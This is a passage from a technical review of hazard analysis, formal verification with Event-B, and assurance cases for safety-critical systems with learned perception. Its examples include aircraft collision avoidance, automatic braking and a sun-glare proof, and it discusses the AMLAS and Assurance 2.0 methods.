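| 6 | What must it control? | A model that predicts the intruder's next positions and the collision risk |
| 7 | What must it appreciate? | The sun's position relative to the camera, and the different angles at which an intruder may be flying |
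| 8 | Which factors came up, and how often? | 104 factors, with the pilot's decision-making mentioned most often (11 times) |

The team revised its answer to question 4 after reaching question 5. The architect had first asserted that detecting intruders was the system's only possible primary purpose in any scenario. The later answers depend on this purpose staying fixed, but the team found it too narrow because it gave them little reason to consider anything beyond detection. They changed the primary purpose to "assisting the ownship pilot in appreciating the open airspace safety", where "ownship" means the aircraft carrying the camera, and made detection one step towards that purpose.

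The method allows such revisions, and the team had already made one to add that the intruder is always moving. But the later one probably affected the result. If a system exists to help the pilot, the pilot will come up often in the analysis, so it is not surprising that the pilot's decision-making was mentioned most. The case study comes from *AVOIDDS*, by Smyers, Katz and colleagues (2023), who expect camera-based detection to be especially important for unmanned aircraft. In their simulator, a program chooses the manoeuvre. An architect who had started with an unmanned aircraft would probably have chosen a different purpose and found a different top factor.

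The answer to question 3 is also too narrow because it lists a missed detection as the camera system's only potential unsafe action. An analyst using STPA would also have to consider false and late detections. For example, a false detection could make an aircraft climb into the path of another.

### What the earlier study left out

Smyers and colleagues used a flight simulator to produce 72,000 images of intruders, with equal numbers for six types of cloud cover, three types of aircraft and four regions of the United States. They also varied the time of day and other conditions. Besides weather, aircraft type, time of day and region, Al-Shareefy and colleagues found factors including the sun's position relative to the camera, birds, drones, fog, humidity, raindrops, and the intruder's distance and attitude (pitch, roll and yaw). They also considered attackers who change the detection threshold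 or delay a warning.

The earlier study by Smyers and colleagues already included some of these factors. They varied the distance to the intruder, the headings of both aircraft, and the pitch and roll of the aircraft with the camera, and they reported that detection became worse with distance. Birds, drones and attackers appear to be new.

The sun's position is a less clear case. The earlier study did not list it as a factor, but it varied between images with the time, the place and the direction of the camera. But all the images were set on 1 January, when the sun never rises more than about 30 degrees above the horizon in any of the four regions, so the dataset contains no images with a high summer sun.

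The AIC study suggested sun angle as a factor, but Smyers and colleagues did not report results by sun angle, so it is unclear how much glare matters. Their detectors performed worst between 15:00 and 17:00, when near collisions were also most common. Either low light or a low sun could explain this. The dataset records each image's time and region and the aircraft's position. If it also includes the camera's direction, researchers could calculate the sun's angle for every image and check whether detection gets worse near the sun.

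Test results can also contradict what an architect would expect. The detectors did worse under a clear sky than under most types of cloud, which Smyers and colleagues had not anticipated. They suggest that clouds may make aircraft stand out by providing a paler background. An architect could include clouds on the list and still be wrong about whether they help or hinder detection.

### Four perspective shifts

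In the follow-up paper, which introduced the term "Unforeseen Emergent Scenarios", Al-Shareefy and colleagues describe a way to find situations that the first list misses. The architect records each interaction as a source, a receiver and an action. The architect also notes whether the interaction is one of control, influence or appreciation, and whether its effect is supportive, obstructive or neutral. Changing one or more of these entries is a "perspective shift". The architect then tries to imagine a situation that fits the changed description. The paper gives an aircraft example of each shift:

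| Shift | Original interaction | Changed interaction | Possible scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the type | The system's advice influences the pilot | The advice controls the pilot | Under stress, the pilot follows every instruction without question |
| Reverse the direction | The weather affects the system | The aircraft affects the weather | A bug or cyberattack alters the weather data that the aircraft uses |
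| Change the effect | The system supports the pilot | It obstructs the pilot, or has no effect | It restricts manoeuvres near a busy airport and delays landings, or enters a diagnostic mode and stops giving warnings |
| Change everything | The system influences the pilot | The pilot controls the system | An attacker uses the pilot's access to change the system's sensitivity |

The first scenario is realistic, and investigators raised a similar concern about overreliance after the Tesla crash in Florida. The second scenario shows how much depends on the person answering. An aircraft can also affect the air directly by leaving turbulence that endangers the aircraft behind it, but the paper does not mention this.

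The shifts could also help with the lorry that carries a striped barrier. A barrier normally obstructs the car. If the architect changes its effect to neutral, they can then ask when a barrier would not block the road. One answer is when a lorry is carrying it away, but a team that did not already know this might think only of a raised barrier.

Each interaction has 17 alternatives, because three types of interaction, two directions and three effects make 18 combinations. A system with 100 interactions would therefore have 1,700 possible scenarios, though the published procedure asks for only four per interaction. Al-Shareefy and colleagues acknowledge that analysing a large number of scenarios could be a problem and suggest researching automated ways to generate them. The method also relies on an accurate model with predefined interactions, as they acknowledge, because it cannot shift an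 interaction that is missing from the model.

#### The security drone

The paper's case study is Eagle Nest, a drone that guards a railway line and has a docking station. The team's earlier analysis had found that local people might point lasers at the drone to disorient it. This led to a requirement that the camera turn away from the laser and then return to its original position.

The team divided the requirement into five interactions and worked through the first type of shift for one of them, "the camera system perception detects laser attack light". Detecting the laser counts as appreciation, so they changed it to control and asked how the camera could control the laser. They suggested that the drone might turn a lens with a reflective coating to send the beam away. They also mention reversing the direction, so that the attacker observes the drone's defences and adapts to them.

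The reflecting lens seems more like a design idea than a hazard, and the paper does not explain how it could hurt anyone. The reflected beam might dazzle a train driver, which would be a good reason for a new safety requirement, but the analyst has to make that connection. Al-Shareefy and colleagues conclude that the case study demonstrates the method's effectiveness. One fully worked scenario is weak evidence for this, especially because the method's developers produced it themselves and did not check whether other methods would have missed it.

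### From hazard analysis to Event-B

Colley and Butler (2012), in *A Formal, Systematic Approach to STPA using Event-B Refinement and Proof*, proposed combining STPA with Event-B. Event-B lets engineers add detail to a model in stages, but their hazard analysis did not proceed that way. Salehi Fathabadi, Snook and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic hierarchical analysis of requirements for critical systems*, addressed this with a method called SHARCS. Analysts start with the purpose of the whole system and then add one component at a time. They repeat six steps at each level:

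1. Draw a diagram showing who acts on what and under which conditions.
2. For each action, identify what goes wrong if it does not happen, happens under the wrong conditions or happens at the wrong time.
3. Write the actions as Event-B events, the conditions as guards and the safety properties as invariants.
4. Run scenarios on the model to check that it behaves realistically, and use a theorem prover to check the invariants.
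5. Correct the analysis or the model wherever these checks reveal a problem.
6. Choose components that would prevent the remaining failures, and analyse those next.

The main example is a secure room that only authorised people may enter. The first model describes people entering and leaving, with the invariant that everyone inside is authorised. Step 2 shows that an unauthorised person entering would be a failure, so the "enter" event gets a guard that requires authorisation, without which the proof fails.

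The team then added a door and replaced the guard with "the door is open". In Event-B, a more detailed guard must be at least as strict as the original, so they had to prove that an open door lets in only authorised people. They could prove this only by assuming that everyone standing at an open door is authorised.

When they ran scenarios on this model, they found that an unauthorised person standing outside could trap an authorised person in the room, because the door would not open for either of them. They therefore assumed instead that whenever the door is open, at least one authorised person is inside or at the door and stops unauthorised people from entering. They consider this more realistic but more dependent on people's behaviour. The formal work revealed an assumption that the informal analysis had missed, although it can't show that people will stop a stranger.

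The analysis continued with a lock, an alarm, an access card and a fingerprint reader, and the diagram grew from three actions to 16. The team stopped at the fingerprint reader, which has to determine whether a finger matches the print stored on the card. The Event-B proofs do not show how often a real reader accepts the wrong finger, a gap similar to the one for a camera and its neural network.

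Salehi Fathabadi and colleagues also applied SHARCS to a level crossing, but neither example includes a learned component. They point out that both systems are well known, so prior knowledge may have influenced the results, and that the method does not cover requirements that something must eventually happen. In *SHARCS*, Salehi Fathabadi, Hoang and Butler (2026) summarise the method and still list tools for translating the diagrams into Event-B as future work.

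The link between SHARCS and AIC comes from *AIC approach for intelligent systems requirements elicitation* (Al-Shareefy, Butler and Hoang, 2024), which combines both with HAZOP. HAZOP is an older hazard analysis method in which analysts apply words such as "more", "late" and "reverse" to each part of a design. The combined method produces scenarios, some hazardous and some offering opportunities, with requirements for how the system should behave in them.

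### Taking sun glare from a question to a proof

The aircraft study ends with its list of factors and contains no formal model. The example below uses invented numbers to show how an engineer could formally model one of those factors, the sun's position.

Question 7 produced the assertion that the system must account for the sun's position relative to the camera. Following SHARCS, the engineer next considers when it would be dangerous for the system to report that the airspace is clear, such as when glare hides an intruder. Suppose tests show that the detector becomes unreliable when the sun is within 20 degrees of the centre of the camera's view. The requirement could then be that the system never reports "clear" when the sun is that close, and reports "camera impaired" instead.

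In the Event-B model, the requirement becomes an invariant:

message = clear ⇒ sun angle ≥ 20°.

One event represents the system's regular check, which reports "clear" only if the detector finds no intruder and the sun is at least 20 degrees away. Another represents the aircraft turning by up to 3 degrees between checks. The check preserves the invariant, but the turn can violate it. If the system reports "clear" at 21 degrees and the aircraft then turns 3 degrees towards the sun, the message is still "clear" at 18 degrees.

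The engineer therefore raises the limit for reporting "clear" to 23 degrees. The proof also needs a second invariant, which is that immediately after a check, the message can be "clear" only if the sun is at least 23 degrees away. Without it, the prover would consider states that can't occur, as with the memory bit at the level crossing. With both invariants, the proof covers every possible sequence of turns.

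Only one of these steps is a formal proof:

| Step | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| AIC question | The sun's position matters | The architect's judgement |
| Hazard analysis | Reporting "clear" is dangerous if glare hides an intruder | The analysts' judgement |
| Requirement | No "clear" within 20 degrees of the sun | Tests of the detector |
| Event-B model | The aircraft turns at most 3 degrees between checks | Flight data and the engineer's translation |
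| Invariant | The message is never "clear" within 20 degrees | Formal proof |

The proof does not show that the airspace is clear when the system reports that it is. In the model, the detector can report anything, so it can miss an intruder at any sun angle. The main detector that Smyers and colleagues trained missed about 9 percent of the intruders in its test images. Sunlight reflected from water could also blind the camera when the sun is far outside the 20 degrees.

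The sun is unusually easy to account for, because conventional software can calculate its position from the time, the aircraft's location and the camera's direction. No such formula exists for birds or patches of fog. A similar rule for fog would need a fog detector, which might itself be a learned component.

### How strong is the evidence for the AIC method?

Al-Shareefy and colleagues want to improve the architect's ability to predict problems, but they do not claim to prove that a list is complete. In most of the eight steps, the architect decides when there is nothing more to add. STPA has the same weakness. The aircraft study includes only one analysis, so it does not show whether a second architect would find the same 104 factors. Researchers who compared analysts using other systems-based methods found only weak to moderate agreement.

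The method also counts how often each factor is mentioned, and the team considers the most frequently mentioned factors the most influential. But the counts depend on the architect's wording. An architect who writes "sun position" in some answers and "glare" in others would split the mentions between two factors. The team also sensibly warns that rarely mentioned factors may be a source of surprises, so a low count is no reason to ignore a factor. To measure influence, engineers could change one factor at a time in a simulator and record how often aircraft come too close. Smyers and colleagues did something similar when they ran 8,640 simulated encounters under 288 combinations of conditions.

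The comparison with the earlier aircraft study is not controlled. Smyers and colleagues were building a dataset and a simulator, and did not set out to list every factor that could matter. The Southampton team also started from their description. A fairer test would give several teams the same description and amount of time, with some using AIC and others using STPA or ordinary discussion. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner ran a similar experiment on three older methods with only 21 students, so such a test need not be expensive.

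Al-Shareefy and colleagues argue that AIC is broader than STAMP, the accident model behind STPA, because STAMP may overlook interactions outside control loops. They also argue that HAZOP's guide words may not suit every kind of interaction. Both arguments are plausible but untested. In their paper on eliciting requirements, they planned to compare AIC with SHARCS and STPA on another case study, but neither of their two later papers includes such a comparison, and no independent evaluation appears to have followed.

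### Starting from STPA instead

Other researchers have connected hazard analysis to formal verification without AIC. Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and Nancy Leveson's *A comprehensive safety engineering approach for software-intensive systems based on STPA* (2016) starts with the variables in a controller's process model. Analysts combine the values of these variables to find the contexts in which each command is unsafe. They turn the results into software requirements, write the requirements in temporal logic, and use a model checker to test a model of the software against them.

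For the aircraft, the variables might be whether the detector has found an intruder, whether the sun is too close to the camera's view and whether the latest image is up to date. These three yes-or-no variables have eight combinations, and reporting "clear" is acceptable in only one of them.

*From STPA to Safe Behavior Models* (2024) proposes a way to translate unsafe control actions into linear temporal logic, which has operators such as "always" and "eventually". The glare rule would become "always, if the sun is within 20 degrees, the message is not 'clear'". The same logic can express "whenever glare begins, a warning eventually follows", a type of requirement that SHARCS does not cover. However, SHARCS lets engineers prove safety properties for a simple design and preserve them as they add components.

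Working through every combination is more systematic than asking an architect to imagine unsafe situations, but it covers only the variables on the list. If nobody had thought of the sun, the analysts would have had four combinations instead of eight, and could have checked them all without finding the danger. The AIC questions are meant to help earlier, by suggesting variables for an STPA team to combine and check.

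## How is the evidence assembled into a case that the system is safe enough?

By the end of development, the makers of a car with automatic braking may have a proof about the braking rule, results from thousands of test runs and a list of hazards that experts consider thorough. Each supports a different claim, and none is enough to show that the car is safe to sell. An assurance case is a structured argument that connects such evidence to a claim about the whole system in a stated use. Engineers also call it a safety case when the claim concerns safety. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) trace the idea to the 1970s, when safety cases began to include an argument for how the design and the checks together ensure safety. In the 1990s, engineers began organising that argument as a tree of claims, with evidence at the bottom.

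### A small case for automatic braking

Suppose the top claim is that the car hits a stationary barrier in fewer than one approach in 1,000, on a dry road in daylight, at up to 20 m/s and with the barrier visible from at least 60 metres. A real manufacturer would need a much stricter limit, but this one keeps the numbers small. As in earlier examples, the car brakes fully when its distance estimate falls to 39 metres. Four subclaims support the top claim:

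| | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the estimate is never more than 3 metres too large, the car stops at least 1 metre short of the barrier | A proof from the equations of motion |
| 2 | The brakes act within half a second and slow the car by at least 8 m/s² | Measurements on the car |
| 3 | The estimate is more than 3 metres too large in fewer than one approach in 1,000 | 3,000 random test approaches without a violation |
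| 4 | The test approaches are typical of those the car will meet | The judgement of engineers who know the roads |

If all four hold, a collision can happen only in an approach that breaks the 3-metre limit, and such approaches are rare enough.

The proof covers every speed up to 20 m/s, but it assumes the braking performance in subclaim 2, which only measurements can establish. The test approaches show how the network handles real images, though a worse network would have had about a 5 percent chance of passing by luck. No calculation can show that future roads will resemble the test roads, so subclaim 4 depends on judgement. The argument also assumes that the barrier doesn't move. It doesn't cover needless braking, which would require a separate claim.

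A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose a reviewer notices that all 3,000 tests took place around midday, although a low sun could hide the barrier. The team runs 200 more approaches towards a low sun, and the estimate breaks the limit in 14 of them, or 7 percent. If 2 percent of real approaches face a low sun, these alone would cause about 1.4 violations per 1,000 approaches. The argument no longer supports the top claim, although the claim could still be true because some violations may not end in a collision.

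The team could retrain the network and repeat the tests. It could also remove low sun from the operational domain, since conventional software can calculate the sun's position. The case would then need a fifth subclaim, that the car never drives itself towards a low sun. Handing control to the driver also creates new hazards. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) describes the same effect in aircraft, where engineers who add a fire suppression system to an electronics bay must then consider how that system could fail.

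### AMLAS

A team that writes its case after training the network may find out too late that some evidence is missing. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, present a method from the University of York in which developers build the case alongside the learned component. It has six stages:

1. Scoping: decide what the system needs from the component.
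2. Requirements: express those needs in terms that apply to the network.
3. Data: state what the data must contain, then collect and check them.
4. Learning: train the network and test it during development.
5. Verification: check it independently against each requirement.
6. Deployment: install it in the system and test the two together.

Each stage includes a template for its part of the argument. If the team finds a problem in a later stage, it may have to return to an earlier one.

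Hawkins and colleagues use a pedestrian detector as an example. The stage 1 requirement is that when the car is 50 metres from a crossing, the detector must identify pedestrians on or near the crossing in their correct positions. In stage 2, this becomes a requirement on the network's output. Each box the network draws around a pedestrian may be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box containing the whole person. A network that never drew a box would satisfy this, so developers also need a requirement about missed pedestrians.

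In stage 5, the verifiers use data that the developers have not seen. They can use tests, formal proofs or both, but they must justify why a formal property captures the original requirement. Hawkins and colleagues warn that a proof covering changes of less than 0.06 to each pixel value in one image reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

The example for stage 6 is a detector with a target of 80 percent accuracy on single frames. The system compensates for errors by taking the majority result from a series of frames. With five frames and independent errors, the majority would be wrong about 6 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for a single frame. But errors can occur together, so an assurance case that relies on the majority result needs evidence about how often they do.

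AMLAS mainly covers networks that developers train in advance on labelled examples. It takes the system's safety requirements as given, so the wider safety case has to justify them. The verification template includes a claim that the formal model represents the real network and that the assumptions about the network's surroundings are valid, but Hawkins and colleagues do not develop the argument for this claim. For a network that processes camera images, it is probably the hardest claim in the safety case to support.

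### Assurance 2.0

AMLAS helps a team produce the parts of an argument. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, focuses on whether the argument holds. They want every reasoning step to be deductive, meaning the subclaims guarantee the claim above them instead of just making it likely.

A team might argue that a car is safe because it has dealt with every hazard on its list. This step is not deductive, because the list may be incomplete. Adding the side claim "the list contains every hazard" makes the step deductive and also exposes the weak point, since the team now has to support that claim. If it has no evidence yet, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest a placeholder that marks the step as unfinished, so that nobody forgets the gap.

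They also ask whether the evidence distinguishes between a claim and its opposite. One measure they recommend is

(P(e | c) − P(e | ¬c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | ¬c)),

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing evidence e if claim c is true, and P(e | ¬c) is the probability of seeing it if c is false. The result is near 1 for strong evidence, near 0 for weak evidence and negative for evidence against the claim.

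Suppose the car's distance estimate breaks the 3-metre limit once in 10,000 approaches if the claim is true and once in 500 if it is false. A run of 100 approaches without a violation then has a probability of 99 percent if the claim is true and 82 percent if it is false, so the measure is only 0.09. For 3,000 approaches, the probabilities are 74 percent and about 0.2 percent, and the measure rises to 0.99. But if the claim concerns a low sun and all the tests took place at midday, the results would be equally likely whether the claim is true or false, so the measure would be 0 however many tests the team runs.

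Bloomfield and Rushby do not usually recommend calculating numbers. They think rough ratings such as "low" or "high" are enough to make engineers ask whether they would have seen the same evidence if the claim were false. In their example, a team has checked the program that judges test results, but only against the previous version of the system. If the requirements have changed since then, that check provides no evidence about the new ones. Test results from before a network was retrained have a similar weakness.

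A defeater can undercut a claim by showing that the evidence for it is inadequate, or rebut the claim with evidence that it is false. In the braking case, the reviewer's remark about midday undercut subclaim 4, and the 14 violations rebutted subclaim 3. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend searching systematically for both kinds. A team can even write a countercase, an argument that the system is unsafe, and see how much of it they can refute.

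The team may accept the top claim once it has dealt with every doubt it found and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Minor doubts can remain, but *Assessing Confidence in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2022) requires people to accept them consciously and record the decision in the case. *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) examines a case from four perspectives: the soundness of its logic, the probability of its claims, its response to challenges and the risks that remain.

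### Uncertainty that remains

The National Academies conclude that learned perception will never be perfect and that designers must allow for its errors. They also consider formal methods too limited for large networks, so developers have to depend on testing. The 2026 verification competition has since shown that size alone does not prevent a network from being verified, but its traffic sign results suggest that formal methods are still too limited for road images.

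They are also cautious about detectors for unfamiliar objects. A network trained to separate known classes learns only the features it needs for that task. If it can tell cars from lorries by their height, it may never learn to represent length, so it may not distinguish a car towing a long, low trailer from any other car.

A system can still respond sensibly to its own uncertainty. The National Academies suggest that a car unable to identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and move closer, where recognition may be easier. The assurance case can include a claim that the car keeps enough room to stop while an object remains unidentified. This claim may be easier to support than one that the network recognises everything, but engineers would still need evidence that the car detects the object at all.

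*Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy* (Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti, 2025), a paper for the 2026 Safety-Critical Systems Symposium, starts from the causes of uncertainty in assurance arguments. It identifies extensions to conventional methods that could bring autonomous systems closer to the integrity of conventional ones, but claims only that combining these extensions in one framework "may go some way" towards reducing the gaps. If some uncertainty remains whatever the developers do, a single approval before release is not enough, and the team has to keep checking whether the argument's weakest claims still hold.

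### What standards bodies and regulators ask for

#### Road vehicles

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, applies to safety-related electrical and electronic systems that use AI in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds. According to the summary of the draft, it covers safety requirements, the quality and completeness of data, design measures that limit failures, verification and validation, and the evidence for an assurance argument. The aim is to make a convincing claim that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

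The ISO document focuses on machine learning but does not go into detail about specific methods such as deep neural networks. A manufacturer can therefore use it to structure a case for the braking system, but still has to justify why 3,000 test approaches, or 3 million, are enough.

ISO published it in December 2024 as a Publicly Available Specification, which is not a full international standard. The Serbian standards institute's record shows that ISO marked it for revision (stage 90.92) in February 2026, so manufacturers who follow the first edition should expect the text to change.

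The National Academies also cite UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, as a good example of how to develop safety cases. The standard requires developers to support each safety claim with evidence and reasoning.

#### Aviation

As Bloomfield and Rushby explain, the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, engines and propellers but does not certify software separately. It considers software only as part of a particular function in a particular aircraft. A collision-avoidance network therefore could not receive a certificate valid in every aircraft, however well it performed in tests.

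The standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE have worked on a joint process standard for machine learning in aviation, ED-324/ARP6983, and the European regulator EASA has issued guidance for developers. Developers can also follow the runtime assurance standard described earlier and surround the network with verified components.

#### Nuclear power

*Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) is a report by the consultancy Adelard for the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the UK's nuclear safety regulator. The report is advice to ONR, not a statement of what ONR will accept.

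Adelard recommends analysing the whole system, including its operators, before concentrating on the AI component. It considers hazard analysis very difficult for current AI applications because their expected behaviour is usually unspecified and their decisions are opaque. Testing can only partly make up for this. Adelard therefore looks for uses in which the wider system can tolerate an unreliable component. Some proposed uses are in design and maintenance, where checking the output may be more feasible.

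The report mostly assumes networks that stop learning before deployment, because Adelard thinks assuring networks that keep learning is probably infeasible in most cases.

This advice closely resembles Bloomfield and Rushby's position that developers should treat learned components as untrusted and make the surrounding system safe. But Bloomfield has listed Adelard as an affiliation, so the agreement is weak evidence that independent experts reached the same conclusion.

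### Objections

#### Confirmation bias

The people who write an assurance case usually want the system approved, so they may look for supporting evidence and explain away the rest, which Bloomfield and Rushby call a natural concern. External reviewers can help, but they typically examine a case only occasionally and mostly late in its development. Considering counterclaims and defeaters at every step is meant to correct the bias earlier.

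A team may still raise only the doubts it knows how to answer. Gohar and Hunter (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases*, note that the search for defeaters has no fixed structure. They sorted real examples into seven broad categories, which reviewers could use as a checklist. Reviewers would still have to think of specific problems themselves, such as the low sun, as they do with STPA's categories of unsafe control actions.

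#### False confidence

A neat diagram of claims and evidence may persuade people even if an important claim is missing. In *Defeater Cards*, Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026) warn that poor records of defeaters, or doubts about the case, could let developers game an audit and project false confidence. They want developers to record who raised each doubt, what expertise that person had and why the team accepted or dismissed it. An outsider could then see, for example, that nobody with experience of cameras had reviewed the braking case.

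Missing requirements are a serious danger in conventional systems too. Bloomfield and Rushby attribute all modern aircraft failures to the step of checking that the safety requirements deal with every hazard, and write that no accident has resulted from a failure in the later step of verifying the system against those requirements. Their examples include the fatal crashes of Boeing 737s with MCAS, a flight-control function whose requirements did not deal properly with a fault in a single sensor. Better proofs against the same requirements would not have prevented such crashes. Learned components are also difficult to verify, so their developers have both problems.

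#### Subjective weighing of evidence

*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) points out that Bloomfield and Rushby give no threshold for how much weight of evidence is enough, presumably because the answer depends on the system. It applies Assurance 2.0 to a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim in that case, that monitoring detects every new kind of attack within a day, is challenged by a defeater. If this doubt is significant and the developers can neither remove nor mitigate it, the top claim fails. If they accept it as a residual doubt, they set it aside and weigh the remaining evidence. Two reviewers could therefore classify the same doubt differently and reach opposite conclusions about the system.

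Writing down the classification at least shows them where they disagree. Numbers can also help. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) considers using them to compare cost with confidence and to see how confidence is spread across an argument. For example, if the team is 95 percent confident in each of the four braking subclaims, its confidence that all four are true could be as low as 80 percent, because the 5 percent doubts may add up. However, the 95 percent figure for subclaim 4 is still a matter of opinion.

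#### Do assurance cases make systems safer?

Aviation's good record comes from a whole process, including hazard analysis, code reviews and extensive testing, so it doesn't show how much the assurance argument contributes. Gohar and colleagues applied their cards to two example systems to show that the format works, and left user studies to future work. Neither aviation's record nor these examples show whether a team that writes an assurance case builds a safer product than an equally careful team that doesn't.

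In the keynote *Correctness, confidence, and context*, Shaw (2026) argues that this is a general weakness of software engineering, which has many ways to gain confidence in a system but has never developed a systematic understanding of their relative merits. Engineers therefore have little basis for deciding whether to spend their next month on more tests, a formal proof or a better argument.

### When field data should reopen the case

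Once the car is on the road, its makers can check claims they previously had to assume. Hawkins and colleagues require developers to monitor the key assumptions throughout operation and to plan what to do if one fails. In their example, a pedestrian detector is suitable only for daylight, so the car measures the light level and returns control to the driver when the light is too low.

They also require a log of erroneous behaviour. Developers first list the errors they expect and decide how the system should respond. For instance, a detector may briefly lose a pedestrian who walks behind another object. People do not disappear, so the system can assume the pedestrian is still there during a gap of a few frames. If gaps in the field data last much longer, that response is no longer justified.

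Near misses can reveal a false assumption before anyone is hurt. Subclaim 1 states that the car always stops at least 1 metre from the barrier if the distance estimate and the brakes stay within their limits. Suppose a car in its operational domain travels 35.6 metres and stops only 40 centimetres from the barrier. Accident statistics would not include this event, but something in the argument must be wrong. One explanation is that the estimate was 3 metres too large, which is within its limit, and the brakes achieved only 7.8 m/s² instead of 8. If so, the team should reopen subclaim 2 and check other cars with the same brakes.

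Gohar and colleagues' Defeater Card gives the team a place to record what should reopen a case. They reviewed 46 papers, derived 16 criteria for documenting defeaters and organised the card around six questions. A card for the low sun might look like this:

| Question | Entry |
|---|---|
| What? | A low sun may make the distance estimate more than 3 metres too large |
| Who? | An independent reviewer with experience of vehicle cameras |
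| When? | During the review of the test log for the first version of the network |
| Where? | The camera and its network, when the car drives towards the sun |
| Why? | All 3,000 tests took place around midday, and an error could cause a collision |
| How? | Exclude driving towards a low sun; reopen the case if glare causes an error under permitted conditions |

The record is also useful after the original engineers leave. A later team that wants to extend the car's operational domain to sunrise and sunset can learn from the card why the restriction exists and which tests they would need.

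Triggers chosen in advance catch only changes that someone foresaw. If a city starts using transparent barriers, the car may miss them and report nothing unusual. Developers also need regular reviews that compare the operational domain with current roads, and outside reports of incidents that the car did not record.

If the developers retrain the network on images of transparent barriers, the proof in subclaim 1 and the brake measurements in subclaim 2 remain valid. But the 3,000 test approaches used the old network and opaque barriers, so the developers need new evidence for subclaims 3 and 4 before they release the update.
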